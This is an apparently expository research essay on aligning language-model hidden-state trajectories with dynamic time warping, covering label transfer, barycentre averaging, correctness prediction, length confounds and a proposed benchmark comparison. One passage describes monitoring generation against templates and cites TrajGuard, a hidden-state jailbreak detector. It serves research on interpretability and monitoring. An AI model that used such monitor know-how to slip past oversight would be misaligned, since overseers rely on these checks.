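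Alignment can transfer a label from one response to another only if what the label describes occurs in both. Gjølbye and colleagues had three language models label every sentence of their programming traces for behaviours such as changing strategy, checking work and voicing uncertainty. Copying labels from one annotated trace would take less work, but a model may change strategy in one trace and not in another. Ordinary DTW would still assign the label to some token in the second trace. A version that can drop tokens would leave the unmatched passage unlabelled, and someone could then label it by hand.

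The alternative to alignment here is a classifier trained on labelled tokens. In *LLM Reasoning as Trajectories*, Sun, Dong and colleagues (2026) asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to begin each step in its GSM8K solutions with "Step 1:", "Step 2:" and so on. For each step number, they trained a linear probe to distinguish the hidden state just before that marker from those just before the other markers. When they let the model choose its own format, the same probes were still 83% to 93% accurate at their best layers. Probes trained on shuffled labels were 59% accurate on average.

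Such probes need many labelled responses, whereas transfer by DTW can start from one. The probes also learn to predict only a step's number. To recognise "the second multiplication" in a particular problem, a probe would need labelled examples of that step. Label transfer therefore makes most sense when there are many responses to one question and few of them are labelled.

### Building an average response

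Averaging responses position by position mixes different steps. DTW barycentre averaging (DBA) aligns them first:

1. Start with a guess, such as one of the responses.
2. Align every response to the guess.
3. Replace each row of the guess with the average of all the rows matched to it.
4. Repeat from step 2 until the rows stop changing.

With squared Euclidean distance, no round can increase the total distance along the alignment paths. Realigning finds the path with the smallest total distance for the current guess, and the average of a set of rows is the point with the smallest total squared distance to them. The result has as many rows as the first guess.

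The result of DBA depends on its starting guess. For example, the sequences (0, 0, 6) and (0, 6, 6), with one number per position, make the same jump at different times. Their position-by-position average is (0, 3, 6), whose middle value appears in neither. If DBA starts from this average and breaks ties in favour of diagonal steps, the average never changes and the total cost stays at 18. If it starts from (0, 0, 6), the total cost is zero, because DTW can match that sequence to both originals exactly. A real response is therefore a safer start than a plain average, and it's worth trying several.

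The soft-DTW version uses gradient descent to lower the sum of the soft-DTW values. In Cuturi and Blondel's tests on ordinary time series, it usually did better than DBA when the smoothing was light. A model may never produce the average of several hidden states, so an average response serves as a reference for measuring distance, but the model may not be able to continue sensibly from it.

Averages can also bias a comparison between groups. Suppose matched rows scatter independently around a common value, with an expected squared distance of *s*² from it. A new response's row then has an expected squared distance of

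*s*²(1 + 1/*n*)

from an average of *n* responses. That is 1.02*s*² for 50 correct responses and 1.20*s*² for five incorrect ones, so a new response looks closer to the correct group even if the two groups don't differ at all. Each average should use the same number of responses, and never the response under test.

### Classifying by the nearest labelled response

A nearest-neighbour classifier computes the DTW distance between a new response and every labelled one, then copies the label of the closest. It needs no training, only a choice of distance function and window, and anyone can read that response to see what the label was based on.

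A nearest-neighbour classifier may predict correctness by matching responses to the same question. These responses share a topic and many words, so a response's nearest neighbour will often be another answer to that question. Suppose a model solves half the questions 90% of the time and the rest 10% of the time. Copying the label of another random response to the same question would be right 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²), compared with 50% for always guessing "correct", without using any information about how either response unfolded.

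He and colleagues found this problem in ordinary probes. They trained linear classifiers on hidden states from about 15% of the way through a solution to predict whether the final answer would be right. They tested the classifiers first across different questions, and then only on ranking right and wrong solutions to the same question. The table gives the average scores over four models. Guessing would score 0.5.

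| Problems | Across questions | Within one question |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.68 | 0.55 |
| MATH | 0.66 | 0.51 |
| BBH logical deduction | 0.72 | 0.52 |

Most of the apparent skill came from distinguishing hard questions from easy ones. A DTW classifier should also be evaluated on the second test, with neighbours drawn only from other responses to the same question.

### Following a response as the model writes it

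DTW can also run while the model is still generating a response. It compares the response with a template, which is a labelled response or an average of several. Each new token adds one row to the table of accumulated distances. For a template of 1,000 tokens, computing that row takes about 8 million operations, while an 8-billion-parameter model needs roughly 16 billion to generate the token.

Comparing an unfinished response with a template requires open-end DTW, which can end the alignment at any element of the template. Ordinary DTW must match the response's latest token to the template's last one, even though the response has not got that far. If the template is (0, 1, 2, 3) and the response so far is (0, 1), the response has followed the template exactly, but ordinary DTW has to match its final 1 to 1, 2 and 3, giving a total distance of 3. Open-end DTW stops at the template's second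 element with a distance of 0, and this stopping point also shows how far the response has got.

The alignment can trigger an alarm when the response stops fitting any part of the template, or when it reaches a part that someone has labelled as dangerous. The average distance since the start responds slowly to a change. If 5,000 tokens fit with a distance of 1 and the next 50 have a distance of 2, the average rises by only 1%, so it is better to track the distance added over the last 50 or so tokens. The threshold also has to allow for repeated checking. If normal responses exceed it at 1% of tokens, a normal response of 1,000 tokens will exceed it ten times on average. It is better to record the highest value in each of many normal responses and use those values to set the threshold.

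A brief search found no study that warps hidden states to detect refusal, deception or jailbreaks. The closest match was *TrajGuard* (2026), which monitors hidden states during generation. It assumes that a jailbreak makes them drift steadily from benign regions towards malicious ones, and that a single odd state is weak evidence of one. Such a monitor tracks where the states are and how long they stay there, so it doesn't need to identify which step of a template the response has reached.

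Sun and colleagues built something closer to a template, again without warping. They projected the hidden states of correct solutions onto principal components, then averaged them at each step. While the model wrote a new solution, they compared each step's hidden state with the average for that step. If the distance at one step or the sum of distances over earlier steps passed a threshold, they nudged the hidden state towards the average.

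Accuracy rose from 75.4% to 83.0% on six-step solutions and from 67.7% to 75.4% on seven-step ones. It fell by 3.2 points on eight-step solutions and 1.2 points on four-step ones, and did not change for two, three or five steps. The published percentages imply a net gain of about 13 correct answers among 1,245 questions, or 1 percentage point. Matching by step number may have limited the gain, since the fourth step of one solution can serve the same purpose as the third step of another. Warped templates might do better, but Sun and colleagues did not try them.

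### How well do the rivals predict correct answers?

Sun and colleagues also used hidden states at step markers to predict whether the final answer would be right. They trained a classifier on GSM8K's training questions and tested it on 1,319 others. Its inputs were the state just before the final answer and the change since the last step.

The best layer reached an AUC of 0.87 with a single random seed, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Over three seeds, the best-layer average was 0.85. The number of steps alone gave 0.65, and signals from the model's next-token probabilities gave 0.77. Balancing the lengths of right and wrong solutions barely changed the classifier's score, so length explains little of it. The classifier did much worse on other material, scoring 0.73 on MATH-500, 0.64 on a general knowledge test and 0.60 on free-format GSM8K solutions.

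Most of the signal came from the state just before the answer. Averaged over layers, that state alone scored 0.81, and adding the change from the last step raised the score to 0.83. Features from the first two or three steps scored 0.61 to 0.63. Correct and incorrect solutions also moved almost equally far between steps 1 and 2 (distances of 170.1 and 169.8), but correct ones moved further between the last step and the answer (115.0 against 101.6). A method that uses only the end of a response doesn't need alignment, because DTW, linear stretching and step markers all match the end of one response to the end of the other.

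For their main result, He and colleagues sampled 32 solutions per question and trained a scorer on pairs of right and wrong solutions to the same question, at the same relative phase. On new questions, its average score for ranking solutions to the same question was 0.80, compared with 0.72 for a conventional probe on the state just before the answer. But the 0.80 comes from the scorer for the final phase, where their formula always puts a solution's last step. The scorer's advantage therefore also comes more from training within questions than from how the formula aligns the middle of the solutions.

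Their attempts to change outcomes instead suggest that the start of a solution matters most. Adding the learned directions to the hidden states of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct throughout a solution raised accuracy on GSM8K from 79.3% to 84.6%. Adding only the first phase's direction, during that phase, raised it to 83.3% and matched the full method exactly on the other two benchmarks. Using only the first phase also requires no warping.

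Vilas and colleagues used no step markers and no training. From their 500-token block averages, *h*₁ to *h*_N, they computed three measures at each layer:

- Net change, ‖*h*_N − *h*₁‖ / *N*, is the distance from start to end, divided by the number of blocks.
- Cumulative change, Σ‖*h*ₙ − *h*ₙ₋₁‖, is the total distance travelled.
- Aligned change is the average cosine similarity between each block-to-block movement and the overall movement from start to end.

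They sampled five traces per problem from three reasoning models on graduate-level science questions, competition mathematics and route-planning problems. All three measures predicted correctness about equally well, with average AUCs of 0.71 to 0.74. Correct traces tended to have more net change and less cumulative change. On unfinished traces, net and cumulative change had AUCs above 0.6 within the first 4,000 tokens.

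Differences in trace length could produce much of this result. Suppose every trace moves 10 units between consecutive blocks and ends 30 units from where it began. A correct trace of 10 blocks then has a cumulative change of 90 and a net change of 30/10 = 3. An incorrect trace of 20 blocks has a cumulative change of 190 and a net change of 30/20 = 1.5. Both measures differ in the direction Vilas and colleagues observed, even though the traces differ only in length.

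They tested length on a different task, choosing one of five answers. Picking the shortest was 1.4 points less accurate, on average, than taking a majority vote, while methods based on the three measures were 2.6 points more accurate and used 48% fewer tokens. This shows that the shortest answer is often wrong, but not how well length would have predicted correctness on the same AUC scale. On the mathematics set, the shortest-answer rule also ranged from 10 points worse to 10 points better, where 10 points is three problems.

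### What length does to a trajectory

Length can strongly affect directness, Gjølbye and colleagues' ratio of straight-line distance to distance travelled. In a random walk of *N* steps, the straight-line distance grows with √*N* and the distance travelled with *N*, so directness falls in proportion to 1/√*N*. A walk of 100 steps has a directness of about 0.1 and one of 10,000 steps about 0.01, though both follow the same rule.

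To remove this effect, they fitted each model's directness to the logarithm of response length, then correlated the residuals with problem difficulty. The table shows the resulting median correlations for six reasoning models and the ordinary instruction-tuned models paired with them.

| Problems | Reasoning models | Ordinary models |
|---|---|---|
| Programming | +0.41 | −0.04 |
| Mathematics | +0.05 | −0.11 |
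| Logic | +0.26 | +0.24 |

For the reasoning models on programming problems, the uncorrected median was −0.73, so the correction reversed its sign.

The ranking of models depends on which length correction is used. Fitting directness to 1/√*N* gave almost the same ranking as the original logarithmic correction, with a correlation of 0.96. Taking logarithms of both directness and *N* gave a ranking unrelated to the original (−0.003), and comparing responses within bands of similar length tended to reverse it (−0.62). The gap between reasoning and ordinary models on programming problems appeared under all four corrections, but its size varied.

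DTW cost also depends on length, even after normalisation. If wrong answers tend to be longer, a nearest-neighbour classifier that uses raw totals will tend to match short responses with other short responses, which are mostly correct. The classifier could then score well without using anything in the hidden states.

The cost can be corrected for length in the same way. A researcher computes the normalised cost for many unrelated pairs, fits it as a function of the logarithms of the two lengths and the difference between them, and subtracts the predicted cost from that of each real pair. The fit uses unrelated pairs because length and difficulty rise together in real pairs, so fitting on those could remove part of the effect under study. The results should include the raw cost, the corrected cost and the cost under at least one other correction. If these lead to different conclusions, the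 finding depends on an assumption about length.

### A comparison that would settle it

None of these studies of simpler measures ran DTW on the same responses, so their results don't show whether it would have done better or worse. A direct test would compare methods on the same set of responses, where the methods differ only in how they match tokens.

A good first test uses GSM8K with step markers. The researcher samples 32 solutions per question and keeps the questions that have both right and wrong solutions. For each question, the researcher picks one correct solution as the reference and divides it into ten equal stretches. Each matching rule then gives ten numbers per solution, one for each stretch, by averaging the distance between the reference tokens in that stretch and the tokens matched to them. A small classifier, trained on some questions and tested on others, uses these ten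 numbers and the solution's length to rank right solutions above wrong ones within each question.

| Method | Why include it |
|---|---|
| Length and number of steps alone | Shows what needs no hidden states |
| State just before the answer | Shows what needs no matching |
| Net and cumulative change | Shows what needs no reference |
| Linear stretching | Allows only steady progress |
| Step markers, stretched within each step | Uses the boundaries written in the text |
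| DTW | Allows uneven progress, with no markers |
| DTW path borrowed from another pair of similar lengths | Warps as much, but in the wrong places |

The first three don't use the ten distances, so the classifier gets a few numbers specific to each instead. The layer, the scaling of the states and the warping window should be chosen using separate questions. Someone choosing among answers in practice would not have a correct reference, but the comparison between matching rules is fair because they all use the same one.

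A study should report how much DTW improves on linear stretching, with a confidence interval from resampling whole questions. The test needs many questions because Sun and colleagues' score had a spread of 0.039 over three seeds, and the gain from warping could easily be smaller than that. DTW should also beat the borrowed path, for the same reason it should beat a shuffled control.

Long reasoning traces would come next, and their hidden states are already available in a public archive from Gjølbye and colleagues. The archive covers 1,500 problems, with at least five responses per problem from each model and 30 for some problems from one of the models. It saves states for only every tenth token, so even a trace of 32,768 tokens has only about 3,277 rows. Running the recurrence for all 435 pairs among 30 such traces would take about three seconds at the GPU speed Yang and colleagues measured.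 Step markers would be a weaker alternative to alignment here, because these traces may not number their steps and the archive may not include the state for the token before a marker.

On GSM8K, the markers also show in which solutions one step takes up an unusual share of the tokens. Linear stretching fails on those solutions, so the researcher should report them separately. If DTW does no better on them, an average gain over all solutions probably comes from something other than DTW's handling of uneven step lengths.
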